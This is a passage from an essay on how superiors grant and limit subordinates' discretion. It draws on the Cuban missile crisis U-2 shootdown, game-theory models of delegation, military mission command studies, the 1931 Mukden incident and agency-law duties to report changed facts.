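If Pliyev had never had permission to use nuclear weapons on his own, the telegram confirmed this. If he had received permission orally, the telegram's effect is less clear, because Malinovsky did not mention any earlier permission or say what Pliyev should do if he lost contact with Moscow. An officer who remembered his instructions from the summer might have thought that they still covered a loss of contact, much as Stuart could think that Lee's first letter still applied after the second.

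Five days later, at 16.30 on 27 October, Malinovsky removed most of the doubt. He told Pliyev that he could "categorically confirm" that Pliyev was prohibited from using nuclear weapons from missiles, Lunas or aircraft without orders from Moscow. The Archive takes this as indirect evidence that officers in Cuba had believed they could use them without such orders, but the word "confirm" is equally consistent with Malinovsky thinking he had already forbidden it. The Archive also concludes that the officers would almost certainly have used the weapons if the Americans had landed. That is possible, since the telegram did not physically prevent them from doing so, but after 27 October they would have had to disobey a plain order.

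### The U-2 on 27 October

Pliyev's subordinates did break an order that day, but it concerned ordinary anti-aircraft missiles. The historian Serhii Plokhy reconstructs the events in Air & Space Forces Magazine, largely from Soviet officers' recollections.

On the evening of 26 October, Pliyev told Moscow that he would use all his anti-aircraft weapons if American aircraft struck his positions. Plokhy writes that Khrushchev and Malinovsky approved this. The CPSU Central Committee's *Presidium Protocol 62* (1962) records the approval of a proposal from "Pavlov". That was Pliyev's code name, but the translator thinks this Pavlov was the Soviet ambassador, so the protocol does not establish what Moscow had approved.

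The attack did not come. At about eight the next morning, as Major Nikolai Serovoi remembered it, Pliyev ordered his air defences to fire only if the enemy attacked them directly. Pliyev's deputy Leonid Garbuz remembered a ban on shooting at American planes without Pliyev's own order. The two accounts give different conditions, but a single plane taking photographs met neither.

About an hour later, Soviet radar picked up a U-2, an American reconnaissance plane flown by Major Rudolf Anderson. As it crossed the island, regimental commanders pressed Serovoi for permission to shoot, and he rang Pliyev's headquarters. Pliyev, who had kidney disease and had been awake all night, had gone to rest. General Stepan Grechko, his deputy for air defence, was on duty. Garbuz arrived at about ten, and Grechko told him that Washington would have the plane's pictures within hours. When the radar operator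 reported that the plane would be back over Guantanamo in five minutes, Grechko decided to shoot it down. "I guess we'll both answer for it," he said, and Garbuz agreed.

The plane then disappeared from the radar for a few minutes. Nobody used that time to reconsider, and when the plane reappeared, a missile crew shot it down, killing Anderson.

Nobody had told Grechko that he could make the decision himself if he could not reach Pliyev. Eisenhower had given his commanders authority in advance for that situation, and even the unsigned Soviet draft had a clause for lost contact. Without such a provision, the existing order stays in force when a superior cannot be reached. Grechko seems to have understood this, since he expected to answer for what he did.

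He also had little to gain by firing. Malinovsky (1962), in *Note, R. Malinovsky to Comrade N.S. Khruschev*, gave the purpose as keeping the photographs from the Americans, but Pliyev and Garbuz had concluded the evening before that the Americans had already found many of the missile sites. The possible loss was a war. If that loss was even a hundred times the gain, Grechko needed to be 99 per cent sure that firing would not start one. (He may have believed that the war was starting anyway, in which case waiting would have seemed far more costly to him.)

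Finding Pliyev might not have been enough, because the most important information was in Moscow. That day the Soviet leaders had approved a letter offering to remove the missiles in return for American concessions in Turkey, and had decided to broadcast it at 5 p.m. By Malinovsky's account, the U-2 entered Cuban airspace at 5 p.m. Moscow time and his troops shot it down at 6:20. The next day Malinovsky told Pliyev that he had been "too hasty", because an agreement to avert an attack had been emerging. Malinovsky wrote as if Pliyev had made the decision himself. Khrushchev's aide Oleg Troianovsky later remembered the culprit as a "middle-rank" commander, but the man was a general and one of Pliyev's deputies.

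Kennedy and his advisers could tell that Soviet troops had fired the missile but not that they had done so against orders. Kennedy called it an escalation and asked how it could fit with Khrushchev's latest messages. Robert McNamara, his defence secretary, replied that he did not know how to interpret it. Plokhy argues that both leaders then moved towards a settlement because they feared losing control. If Plokhy is right, Grechko's decision helped to end the crisis, but Grechko could not have known that it would, and Kennedy might have responded with an air strike.

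## How much discretion to grant: the game theory of delegation

A driver with as much at stake as his manager will stop where she would want him to. Suppose instead that he earns a bonus for each delivery but the truck belongs to her. If the feed arrives, they each gain 10, but if the deck gives way, he loses only 5 while she loses 30. His threshold, *L*/(*G* + *L*), is 5/15, or one third, while hers is 0.75. The scrape marks on the pier have lowered the probability that the bridge is sound to 0.6, which is above his threshold but below hers, so he will cross when she would want him to stop. The expected value of crossing is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5 = 4 for him and −6 for her.

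She could make him pay for the truck if it is lost, but few drivers could afford one, and the threat might make him too careful. If he lost 30 with the truck and gained only 2 from a delivery, he would want to be 94 per cent sure the bridge would hold. She could also tell him to stop if he sees marks, which was worth 6.9 an afternoon to her when he shared her interests. Now that he doesn't, he will cross anyway and say he saw none, so she gets only 6.0, the same as from an unconditional approval.

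The manager cannot see what the driver saw at the pier, but she can often check afterwards what he did. Game theorists have therefore focused on approvals that restrict the subordinate's actions and let him judge the facts.

### The best limit for a biased subordinate

The economist Bengt Holmström first defined the *delegation problem*, in *On The Theory of Delegation* (1980). A superior must choose the set of actions a subordinate may take, and she cannot reward or fine him for what he picks. The subordinate then learns the facts and takes the permitted action he likes best.

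Suppose the driver also decides how much feed to take. The farmer tells him what the farm needs, but the manager cannot find this out. Let *s* be the need, in units of ten tonnes. The manager thinks every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. If the driver takes *y*, her loss is (*y* − *s*)², because spare feed spoils, a shortage harms the cattle, and large errors are much worse than small ones. He earns commission by weight, so he would like to take *s* + *b*, where his bias *b* is at most one half. His loss is (*y* − *s* − *b*)².

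If she gives him no discretion, she can do no better than fix the load at 0.5, and her average loss is 1/12, or 0.0833. With full discretion he always takes *b* too much, and she loses *b*². Between these extremes she can set a cap, *c*, and let him take anything up to it. Her average loss is then

*b*²(*c* − *b*) + [*b*³ + (1 − *c*)³]/3

The first term covers needs up to *c* − *b*, where he can take what he wants and takes *b* too much. The second covers greater needs, where he takes *c*. As she raises the cap, her average loss changes at the rate *b*² − (1 − *c*)². The best cap is *c* = 1 − *b*, where this rate is zero, and her average loss is then *b*² − 4*b*³/3.

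If his bias is one tonne (*b* = 0.1), she should let him take up to nine tonnes. The cap stops him only when the farm needs more than eight. Needs between eight and ten tonnes average nine, so nine is the best single load for that range.

| What the manager says | Average loss | Loss if the farm needs 14 tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| "Take five tonnes" | 0.0833 | 0.81 |
| "Take up to nine tonnes" | 0.0087 | 0.25 |
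| "Take what you think best" | 0.0100 | 0.01 |

Most of her gain comes from letting him use what he knows. Full discretion removes 88 per cent of the loss she would have with a fixed load, and the cap removes only 13 per cent of the rest. A larger bias makes the cap lower and more important. At a bias of five tonnes, the cap is 0.5, the load she would have fixed without him, so he has no useful discretion left.

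A cap is not always the best rule. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) gives conditions under which the superior should permit a single unbroken range of actions, and shows that they hold when the two sides' preferences are sufficiently aligned. Suppose the manager forbids loads between four and six tonnes. At some needs the driver will drop to four, which she likes, and at others he will jump to six, which she doesn't. Since large errors hurt her disproportionately, the gap helps her only if the drops are much more likely than the jumps. *Optimal delegation and information transmission under limited awareness* (Auster and Pavoni, 2024) shows that, with squared losses and a constant bias, such a gap can't help if the likelihood of a need doesn't fall too steeply as needs rise. For a one-tonne bias, any need must be at least about 37 per cent as likely as the need one tonne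 below it. The manager's belief easily meets this condition, because she thinks all needs up to ten tonnes are equally likely.

### When the farm needs fourteen tonnes

Suppose that a flood has driven a neighbour's herd onto the farm, which now needs fourteen tonnes, so *s* is 1.4. The manager never considered a need above ten. Her cap limits the driver to nine tonnes, which leaves the farm five short, a loss of 0.25. With full discretion he would have taken fifteen, one too many, and the loss would have been 0.01.

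Her cap was right given what she believed. On ordinary trips it leaves her better off than full discretion would, by 0.0013 on average, but on this trip it leaves her worse off by 0.24. If more than about one trip in 180 is like this, she would do better with no cap. She can't calculate this in advance because she has never thought of such a trip.

She could instead be wrong about the driver. If he wants to take four tonnes more than the farm needs, and she thinks he wants only one more, the nine-tonne cap gives her an average loss of about 0.102. She would have lost less by fixing the load at five tonnes and ignoring him. A superior therefore has a reason to loosen her limits if she suspects she has misjudged the range of possible facts, and to tighten them if she suspects she has misjudged the subordinate, and at a busy depot she may well suspect both.

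If she tries to fix this by saying "up to nine tonnes, and ring me if the farm needs more", the driver has a reason to exaggerate the farm's need, because he wants more than nine tonnes whenever the farm needs more than eight, and he knows that she cannot see the farm.

### Asking for advice instead

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses how much a superior can learn from someone whose interests differ from hers and who faces no penalty for what he says. If the manager believed the exact figure the driver gave her, he would add a tonne to it. If she subtracted a tonne to correct for this, he would add two. The paper shows that she can rely only on vague reports, in which the driver divides the range of possible figures into intervals and reveals only which one contains the true figure.

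With a one-tonne bias, there can be at most two intervals. The driver says either "under three tonnes" or "over three tonnes", and the manager sends 1.5 or 6.5 tonnes. If the farm needs exactly three, he would like to take four, which is 2.5 tonnes from either load, so he doesn't care which he gets. If it needs less, he prefers the smaller load, and if it needs more, the larger, so he has no reason to lie. Her average loss is 0.0308, which is lower than if she fixed the load at five tonnes but about three times what it would be if she let him decide.

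Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, found more generally that a superior does better to hand over the decision than to ask for advice, provided that the conflict of interest is not too large relative to her own uncertainty. In the feed example, a three-tonne bias is too large. Her loss is then 0.09 under full discretion and 0.083 with a fixed load, although a seven-tonne cap would still reduce it to 0.054.

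Dessein also found that keeping a right of veto usually makes the superior worse off unless the conflict is extreme, even though she need not use it. Presumably a driver who fears the veto shapes his proposal to get past her, so she learns less about the farm from it. These models assume that the manager cannot check what the driver tells her, so they don't show that subordinates should never refer back. The case for ringing her is strongest when he can prove what surprised him, for example by photographing a neighbour's herd.

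Delegation also depends on the superior keeping her word. If the driver loads six tonnes, the manager can work out that the farm needs five, and she would like to take one tonne off the truck. Once the driver expects her to do that, his choice of load becomes another vague message. *Relational Delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2007) examines whether repeated dealings can keep a superior to her word when no contract does. In its model, the superior deals with a long series of subordinates, so she has a reason to protect her future dealings. When the subordinate's bias is small, her best arrangement for almost any distribution of the facts is to set a threshold and let the subordinate decide everything on one side of it.

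### Formal and real authority

So far the driver has learned the facts without effort. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) assumes instead that both people must work to learn them. It distinguishes *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over the decision.

Suppose the bridge has closed and someone must choose among several back roads, some of them impassable. The manager and the driver each have a favourite road but must study them all to find out which it is. When the manager has formal authority, she picks her own favourite if she has studied the roads. If she hasn't, she approves whatever the driver recommends, because his choice is better for her on average than a blind guess. The driver then has real authority, even though the manager gives the approval. Such an approval is especially likely to rest on a false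 assumption, because only the driver has checked anything.

Let *E* be the chance that she learns about the roads and *e* the chance that he does. Her best road is worth *B* to her, and his favourite is worth on average a fraction *α* of that. If she keeps formal authority, she can expect

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB*

less the cost of her own effort. The more she studies the roads, the more often she overrules him, so the less he bothers to study them himself. If she gives him formal authority, she can expect

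*eαB* + (1 − *e*)*EB*

again less the cost of her effort. He now works harder, because his work is no longer wasted when she knows the roads too, but whenever he is informed he takes his own favourite.

To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose the best road is worth 1 to each of them and her favourite is worth 0.5 to him. Either of them can learn about the roads with probability *x* by making an effort that lowers their own payoff by *x*².

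| What his favourite is worth to her | Who has formal authority | Chance that she learns | Chance that he learns | Her payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Manager | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | Driver | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| 0.9 | Manager | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | Driver | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.47 |

A principal should keep a decision when her interests differ a good deal from the agent's and delegate it when they nearly agree. Aghion and Tirole add that she should keep decisions she already knows a lot about, since the agent's initiative is then worth little to her.

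The same model gives one reason why subordinates keep quiet. If the driver tells the manager something that makes the roads easier for her to study, she is more likely to find her own favourite and overrule him. He then gets whatever her favourite is worth to him, instead of a chance *e* of getting his own. In the first row of the table he gains by telling her, because 0.5 is more than 0.29. If her favourite were worth only 0.2 to him, he would say nothing. A driver with formal authority can't be overruled, so giving him the decision can make him more willing to share information as well as more diligent.

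Aghion and Tirole found that the more urgent a decision is, the less the superior investigates before approving it, so real authority passes to the subordinate without anyone deciding that it should. Overload has the same effect. They argue that a well-run firm gives each superior more subordinates than she can properly supervise, because a busy superior can credibly promise not to interfere. But an overloaded superior also approves more bad proposals and is less likely to notice that a fact behind one of them has changed.

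She has ways to limit the damage. If one of the roads would be disastrous for her, she can refuse to approve any road until he shows her that it is not that one, even if she knows nothing else about it. This works only if he can give her evidence she can verify. She can also let him start and step in later if the stakes turn out to be high enough to justify the trouble of reversing him, which Aghion and Tirole call contingent delegation. This suits a choice of road, because she can phone him and have him turn round, but it is useless once the truck is on a failing bridge.

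Their basic model leaves out pay because it assumes the subordinate does not respond to money. When they add pay, a higher reward for the outcomes the superior wants makes the subordinate work harder and gives the superior less reason to check, so the subordinate's real authority grows.

### Options and facts the superior never considered

The nine-tonne cap depended on the manager's belief that every need up to ten tonnes was equally likely. Two papers from 2026 do not assume such a belief. In *Delegation without Priors* (2026), the superior has no reliable idea of how likely each situation is, so she chooses the rule that minimizes her largest possible loss. In the feed example, a fixed cap does not reduce that loss, which is 0.01 under both the nine-tonne cap and full discretion. The best rule in the paper is partly random. The superior draws the subordinate's set of permitted actions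 by lot before he learns the facts. The set contains a default action and a range of higher ones, with a gap between them, so he leaves the default only when the facts call for something well above it.

*Prior-Free Delegation* (2026) also uses randomization. The superior knows what the subordinate wants but not how likely each state of the facts is. If he prefers higher actions than she does, she gives him exactly what he wants in low states, where they disagree little. In other states, she can vary how random the outcome is depending on his report, and learn something from which report he chooses. A depot manager would probably not set load limits at random. The paper also assumes that the superior doesn't know how likely a fourteen-tonne need is, which is different from never having thought of one.

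Models of *unawareness* come closer to the second problem. In Auster and Pavoni's model, the superior doesn't know about some of the available actions. The subordinate knows them all, and before he learns the facts, he can tell her about as many as he likes. She then lists the actions he may take, choosing only from those she has heard of.

Suppose the driver hires a trailer for each load. Trailers come in every weight, and only he has seen the catalogue. If the manager knew the catalogue, she would permit every trailer up to nine tonnes. Auster and Pavoni show that the driver does best to hide the options in a range around her ideal cap and reveal the rest. With squared losses and equally likely facts, the range extends 2(√2 − 1)*b*, or about 0.83*b*, on each side of the cap, where *b* is his bias. If his bias is one tonne, he hides trailers between roughly 8.2 and 9.8 tonnes.

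She would like to stop at nine but now has to choose between stopping at 8.2 and adding the 9.8-tonne trailer. They are equally far from nine, and the model's tie-breaking rule favours him. Although everything he told her was true, her average loss rises from 0.0087 to 0.0095, while his falls by about two thirds.

If the superior had known about the nine-tonne trailer from the start, her subordinate would have had nothing to gain by hiding any of the options. A superior with an hour to investigate before setting a limit should therefore spend it looking for options close to that limit, because her subordinate will tell her about the extreme ones anyway.

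Auster and Pavoni report some evidence for this from an earlier survey of about 1,400 Italian retail investors. Less knowledgeable investors said their advisers had offered them fewer products, and they perceived those products as more extreme. These are the investors' own accounts, so they cannot show that advisers deliberately hid the moderate products. But a wish to keep things simple for beginners would hardly explain more extreme menus.

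It also matters whether the manager lists what she permits or what she forbids. If she lists what she forbids, the driver has no reason to tell her about trailers she hasn't heard of, because he is already allowed to use them. If she knew about every trailer, the two lists would have the same effect.

She can also let the driver come back with a new option once he knows what the farm needs. If he asks for an 8.5-tonne trailer, she learns that it exists and that he prefers it to everything on her list. She accepts if she would have been glad to include it on the list. Because she has never heard of an 8.6-tonne trailer, she can't wonder why he didn't ask for that one, so she sometimes accepts a request she should have refused. Still, for any given list, letting him come back makes her better off on average, under the same kind of condition that makes a cap the best rule.

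But allowing new requests gives the driver a reason to hide more at the start. In the solved example, the manager gains from allowing them only if she already knows of an option within about 1.21*b* of her ideal cap, which here means a trailer within 1.2 tonnes of nine. If the nearest one she knows of is two tonnes away, he can hide enough to get any load he wants, as if she had given him full discretion.

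In these models the subordinate goes back to his superior only when it suits him. That would not be enough for an approval like the manager's. A driver who is keen to cross has every reason not to mention that the barge struck the pier, so the manager needs to make reporting such things a duty. Auster and Pavoni model unforeseen actions, so their results do not strictly cover the collision, which is an unforeseen fact. They point to Lei and Zhao (2021) for a version of their model about facts.

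### Superiors who keep authority at a cost

All these models assume that a superior will grant discretion whenever doing so benefits her. Fehr, Herz and Wilkening tested this assumption in *The Lure of Authority* (2013), using an experimental game in which people could keep the authority to decide or delegate it, and both sides chose how much effort to put in. Many people kept authority even when they would have earned more by delegating it. Those in control put in more effort than was worthwhile for them, and a large percentage of subordinates put in less than their financial incentives justified.

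In the invented example of the back roads, when the driver's favourite is worth 0.9 to the manager, she gets 0.42 if she keeps authority and 0.47 if she delegates, so keeping it loses her about a tenth of her payoff. This assumes the driver still does as much work as is in his own interest. If he stops studying the roads altogether, as a discouraged subordinate might, the best she can get on her own is 0.25.

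Fehr and colleagues think their result suggests that people value authority for reasons other than money. The manager may have further reasons for keeping the decision that a laboratory game leaves out, since she will have to explain a wrecked truck to its insurers and perhaps a death to a family. Her reluctance at the depot could therefore be partly prudence.

Dessein and Holden (2021) model organisations in which people enjoy making decisions for their own sake. Uninformed superiors in these organisations often fail to delegate, and the problem is worst at the top of the hierarchy. Extra layers of supervision restrain biased subordinates, but they also add superiors who may hold on to decisions they know little about. An organisation may therefore work better with a layer removed, either middle or top management.

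## Acting on the superior's purpose when the plan no longer fits

The manager's nine-tonne cap left the farm five tonnes short when a neighbour's herd arrived. She could instead have told the driver that every animal on the farm must have enough to eat until Monday, and left the load, the route and the number of trips to him. He would then have known what to do about the extra cattle, even though she had not foreseen them. Armies call this *mission command*. The superior states the purpose, provides resources and a deadline, and leaves the method to the subordinate.

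In *Friction, Chaos and Order(s)*, Samuels (2014) sorts ways of commanding by whether superiors know more or less about the local situation than their subordinates, whether subordinates should use their initiative, and whether superiors intervene when events don't go as they intended. When superiors know less, the other two criteria give four possibilities.

| | Subordinates should use initiative | Subordinates should follow orders |
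|---|---|---|
| **Superiors intervene** | Enthusiastic amateur | Restrictive control |
| **Superiors do not intervene** | Mission command | Detached control |

In detached control, superiors who know less than their subordinates still issue definite orders, then leave the subordinates to struggle with them. Samuels suspects that modern Western armies may practise this while intending something else.

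### From Moltke to the current manual

Napoleon beat the Prussian army at Jena in 1806. (The U.S. Army's command manual, *ADP 6-0* (2019), gives the year as 1809.) Prussian reformers then spent decades arguing about how to command large armies spread over long distances. They came to think that a commander in the field often understood the battle better than the general staff, and would respond better to threats and brief opportunities if he could decide for himself.

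Helmuth von Moltke became chief of the Prussian General Staff in 1857. Small Wars Journal quotes a rule usually traced to his 1869 instructions for senior commanders, to order "no more than is absolutely necessary". The highest authority gives the shortest and most general orders, and each level below adds the precision it needs. In a passage reprinted in Stewart's *Mission Command* (2009), Moltke explains that subordinate headquarters must understand the purpose of an order so that they can pursue it even when conditions force them to depart from the order. Stewart also retells a story about a major who blundered by following orders and protested that he had been taught to treat a superior's order as the king's. Prince Frederick Charles replied that the king had made him a major because "he believed you would know when not to obey his orders".

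The German army wrote this approach, *Auftragstaktik*, into its drill regulations in 1888. Under American regulations of 1905, officers whose orders might arrive in changed circumstances were to stress the goal and "leave open the means to be employed". The US Army added the term "commander's intent" to its main field manual in 1982. Under the current definition, quoted in From the Green Notebook's *The Science and Art of Command* (2022), this short statement of purpose should help subordinates achieve the results the commander wants "without further orders, even when the operation does not unfold as planned".

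The U.S. Army's account of Auftragstaktik discusses acting against existing orders, which is different from acting without new ones. German leaders had to respond to events as they judged them, even when this "violated previous guidance or directives". This is close to the belief reading of a condition, since an officer who honestly misjudges the battle keeps his authority to depart from the plan. He must still stay within the commander's intent, and the manual adds that the system needs competent subordinates trained to make independent decisions.

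American soldiers have not always thought this description fit their army. In the U.S. Army's *TRADOC CG emphasizes the importance of mission command*, General Townsend, the head of its training command, admitted that many soldiers found mission command "confusing or insincere".

### What company commanders did when the plan failed

Shattuck and Woods (2000), in *Communication Of Intent In Military Command and Control Systems*, tested whether a stated intent leads subordinates to the decision their commander wants. The commanders of four active-duty American battalions each received an order from the level above to defend a sector and prepare to counterattack. Each commander and his staff turned it into a battalion order that included a statement of his intent. His four company commanders then wrote their own orders and briefed him on them, which gave him a chance to correct any misunderstanding.

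An investigator read all these orders and devised two surprises for each battalion. In one, something blocked a company from completing its mission, but the company could still achieve the battalion commander's larger objective. In the other, the company succeeded more easily than expected and had to decide what to do next. The investigators judged that the intent statement contained enough information to guide the company commander in both situations.

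Each battalion commander said how he expected his company commanders to respond to two surprises. The company commanders then faced the same surprises and reasoned aloud on video. He watched the recordings and judged whether their responses matched the ones he had described. Former battalion commanders also watched as neutral observers. The sixteen company commanders gave 32 responses in total.

| What counts as a match | Matches | Share of 32 |
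|---|---|---|
| The battalion commander said it matched | 17 | 53% |
| The same, without three that matched by coincidence | 14 | 44% |
| The same, without three more that differed substantially from his own answer | 11 | 34% |

In the coincidences, company commanders stayed where they were, as their superior wanted, but only because they had misread the situation. Excluding the other three responses is more debatable. The battalion commanders had accepted them because the company commanders were "thinking along the right lines".

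Stewart objects that this tests the wrong thing. An intent can allow several solutions, and a battalion commander who accepts an answer different from his own may be recognising that it falls within his intent. Some of the fifteen rejected responses might also have done so. On this view, 34 per cent is how often company commanders reproduced their superior's solution, and the share that served his purpose could be much higher. The objection is good, but the three coincidences still should not count as successes, because an officer who gets the right answer by misreading the battlefield will probably get the next one wrong.

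The sample is also small. If the 32 responses were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 20 to 52 per cent. But each company commander answered twice, and each battalion commander set the standard for eight answers. If the answers within a battalion had a correlation of 0.2, the 32 would be equivalent to about 13 independent ones, and the interval would widen to roughly 15 to 61 per cent. The 34 per cent figure is therefore not a reliable estimate for the American army, let alone for subordinates in general.

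Officers in the study often chose differently from their superior, even though they had his written intent, a week to plan and a briefing with him. The study cannot show whether the intent statements helped, because every company commander had one when facing the surprises. It also does not show how often intent fails in ordinary operations, because the investigator designed both surprises to fall outside the companies' plans.

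The recordings give some idea of what went wrong. Company commanders who matched their superior first worked out where the friendly and enemy forces were, referred to his intent, and recognised that they had to coordinate with neighbouring units before moving. Those who failed generally did not mention the intent. A few would not act until they had more information, and some kept to their assigned mission while a nearby event threatened the battalion's objective. Reading the intent may have helped the successful officers, or they may have been better officers who also read their orders carefully.

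Company commanders who had worked for their superior longer did not clearly do better, though their time under that superior ranged from a week to 21 months. With sixteen people, only a large effect would have been easy to see.

### Two opposite errors

Some company commanders followed a plan that no longer fitted, while one began a manoeuvre he could not have finished in the time available. Shattuck and Woods connect such failures to earlier research on nuclear power plants, in which Woods and two colleagues found two types of error. In a Type A error, operators keep following rules by rote when they need to do something else. In a Type B error, they adapt without the knowledge or guidance they need to meet the larger goals.

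Both errors arise because the person who plans and the person who acts know different things. The supervisor knows the goals of the whole system but has to plan before she can see what will happen. The subordinate sees what has happened, but only in his part of the system. He risks a Type A error if he ignores what he sees and a Type B error if he ignores what she knows. Supervisors can't avoid the problem by planning more thoroughly. In one field study of technicians using an expert system, the correct solution departed from the planned path in 78 per cent of cases.

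People deciding whether to depart from a procedure face a double bind. They are blamed for inflexibility if they keep to it and fail, and for disobedience if they depart from it and fail. *Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail* (Dekker, 2003) credits this description to *Distant Supervision–Local Action Given the Potential for Surprise* (Woods and Shattuck, 2000). Dekker adds that pressure to comply makes people demand more evidence before they adapt. They may not have time to gather it, so they more often fail to adapt when they should.

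Invented numbers can illustrate the trade-off. Suppose the driver scores how badly the facts seem to fit his plan, and departs from it when the score passes a threshold. The scores follow a bell curve, and they average 1.5 standard deviations higher when the plan has actually failed. The manager can raise or lower the threshold by changing what she punishes.

| What the manager does | Chance that he keeps to a plan that has failed | Chance that he abandons a plan that still works |
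|---|---|---|
| Punishes departures | 50% | 7% |
| Treats both errors alike | 23% | 23% |
| Punishes rigidity | 7% | 50% |
| Treats both alike and trains him to read the signs | 11% | 11% |

In the last row, training has widened the gap between the averages to 2.5 standard deviations. Dekker recommends this kind of remedy, along with studying why practice departs from procedure, though he admits that nobody knows quite how to teach people to adapt well. The table also overstates how well a driver does by rightly abandoning a failed plan, because he may replace it with something worse.

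Dekker supports the argument with cases and reasoning but does not measure the effect of pressure. His main example is an airliner that crashed near Halifax, Nova Scotia, in 1998, killing all 229 people on board. When smoke appeared, the co-pilot wanted to descend quickly and dump fuel early. The captain told him not to descend too fast, worked through the checklists and put off the decision about fuel. The fire then made the aircraft uncontrollable. The case shows how hard it was to tell whether the procedure still fitted. But it is poor evidence that adapting would have saved them, because Canadian investigators later concluded that the crew could not have landed safely at Halifax in the time they had.

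### Does a stated purpose authorise a departure?

An officer who justifies departing from his orders by appealing to their purpose reasons as follows. His superior gave the order to achieve a result. Circumstances have changed, so obeying would no longer achieve it, but another action would. His superior cares more about the result than about the order, so he has her authority to take the other action.

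This is stronger than guessing what she would have decided had she known the facts. Under mission command, she has said in advance that her purpose matters more than her plan, so the officer can rely on a decision she actually made. A company commander can also read the purpose of his mission, whereas Aquinas's guards had to infer why the law kept the gates shut.

A subordinate may learn surprisingly little about the purpose from a superior's statement of intent. The decision researcher Gary Klein examined 35 intent statements from American brigade and battalion exercises. According to Stewart, only eight gave the higher-level goals, while more than a third of the content was about the plan. Klein thought the goals might be missing because no higher unit was taking part in the exercises. An intent that repeats the plan is no help when the plan fails. Shattuck and Woods liken this to giving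 someone a path rather than a destination. They also suggest using hypothetical situations to check what subordinates have understood. For example, the manager could ask her driver, before he leaves, what he would do if he found the road to the farm under water.

The superior may also care more about the order itself than the argument assumes. In a survey reported by Stewart, 30 British and 30 American army officers chose whether their task, its purpose or the higher commander's intent mattered most to them. More than 80 per cent of the British officers chose the intent and none chose the task, while roughly 30 per cent of the Americans chose the task. A subordinate who has worked only for one kind of superior could badly misjudge the other.

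Even a purpose that everyone knows is only one of the superior's aims. The manager wants the feed at the farm before evening, but she also wants the driver and the truck safe, and she set her condition to protect them. If the driver considered only the delivery, he could justify crossing the bridge in high water. Departing from the condition to make the delivery is much harder to justify than changing the route, because she already had the delivery in mind when she limited what he could do to make it.

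Klein's outline of a good intent statement includes such limits as "anti-goals", which are outcomes the commander wants to avoid. American commanders left these out more often than any other part. Australian officers in another survey also rated them the least important, and British officers, asked to list what an intent should contain, named no equivalent. Commanders seem to find it harder to state these limits than to state their goals.

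A superior's aims also include what other subordinates are doing. In the Sinai campaign of 1956, Moshe Dayan gave Israeli commanders a target and a line of advance, and told them not to signal for more men or arms during the fighting. Once, one brigade watched while two others fought for an objective. Each commander may have been serving his assigned purpose, but nobody was coordinating them.

The argument also depends on the subordinate's honesty, since he judges both whether the plan has failed and whether his alternative serves the purpose. A driver who wants to get home can persuade himself of both, and officers can do the same on a much larger scale.

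### Mukden, September 1931

On the night of 18 September 1931, an explosion slightly damaged the Japanese-owned South Manchuria Railway outside Mukden, now Shenyang, in north-east China. The Kwantung Army, the Japanese force that guarded the railway, blamed Chinese soldiers, attacked their barracks and held the city by the next day. Japanese officers had set off the explosion. Two of the army's staff officers, Colonel Itagaki Seishirō and Lieutenant Colonel Ishiwara Kanji, had planned it as a pretext for seizing Manchuria.

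The officers claimed to be serving Japan. They thought the country needed Manchuria's resources and a stronger position against the Soviet Union, and that its civilian government was too timid to secure either. The government wanted to settle its disputes with China by diplomacy. When rumours of a plot reached Tokyo, the army sent Major General Tatekawa Yoshitsugu to restrain the officers. He arrived in Mukden on the 18th but spent the evening at a restaurant, and he had not delivered his message when the shooting started. Tatekawa sympathised with the plotters and may not have tried hard to stop them.

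Officers trained in the German tradition might recognise some of the language. Jakob Meckel, a Prussian major, had taught at Japan's army staff college in the 1880s, and the Japanese army also prized initiative. But mission command lets a subordinate change the means when circumstances no longer fit the plan. Itagaki and Ishiwara manufactured the event they responded to, and they also replaced the purpose. Their army's job was to guard the railway and the Japanese leased territory, and nobody had told it to conquer Manchuria. They could have asked Tokyo for permission by telegraph, but they expected to be refused.

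The plotters' best defence is that the cabinet was not their superior. Under the Japanese constitution the emperor commanded the armed forces, and army leaders insisted that civilian ministers had no say in operations. This makes it harder to say whose purpose counted, but the plotters still lacked authority, because the emperor had not ordered the seizure either. They also presented the explosion as a Chinese attack, so even a superior who shared their ambitions was responding to a false report.

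Itagaki and Ishiwara may have sincerely believed they were saving their country. Mission command requires more than sincerity, since almost anyone who overrides a superior can claim it. The subordinate must also be honest about the facts and about whose purpose he is serving. Otherwise his superior cannot correct him, and her statement of purpose becomes permission to do whatever he thinks best.

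The soldiers who stormed the barracks are harder to judge. A League of Nations commission under Lord Lytton found that the night's operations were not legitimate self-defence, but it did not rule out that officers on the spot had thought they were acting in self-defence. A lieutenant who heard an explosion and then received an order to attack could have honestly believed he was protecting the railway.

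The officers in charge could not use that excuse for long. On 19 September the cabinet decided not to widen the conflict, but two days later the Kwantung Army occupied Kirin, a provincial capital well to the north-east of Mukden.

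## Reporting changed facts and withdrawing an approval

The Japanese cabinet knew what its army was doing in Manchuria and did not stop it. More often, a superior would withdraw an approval if she knew that a fact behind it had changed, so someone has to notice the change and tell her. If nobody calls the depot manager all afternoon, she also has to decide whether that means nothing has changed or only that nobody has reported a change.

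### Who has to speak, and what silence means

American agency law puts most of the burden on the subordinate. Under section 8.11 of the *Restatement (Third)*, an agent must make a reasonable effort to give his principal facts that he knows or should know, if he has reason to know that she would want them or if they are material to his duties. The driver therefore has to tell the manager about the scrape marks on the pier. Section 8.15 gives the principal a narrower duty to warn the agent of dangers in his work that she should know about and he does not. If the county engineer tells the manager that the pier has cracked, she must warn the driver.

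Even if nobody withdraws it, authority also ends under section 3.09 when circumstances should lead the agent to conclude that the principal would no longer agree. A driver who finds a barge wedged under the bridge deck therefore cannot rely on his manager's earlier approval to cross. If the manager changes her mind, section 3.10 makes the withdrawal effective only once the driver has notice of it.

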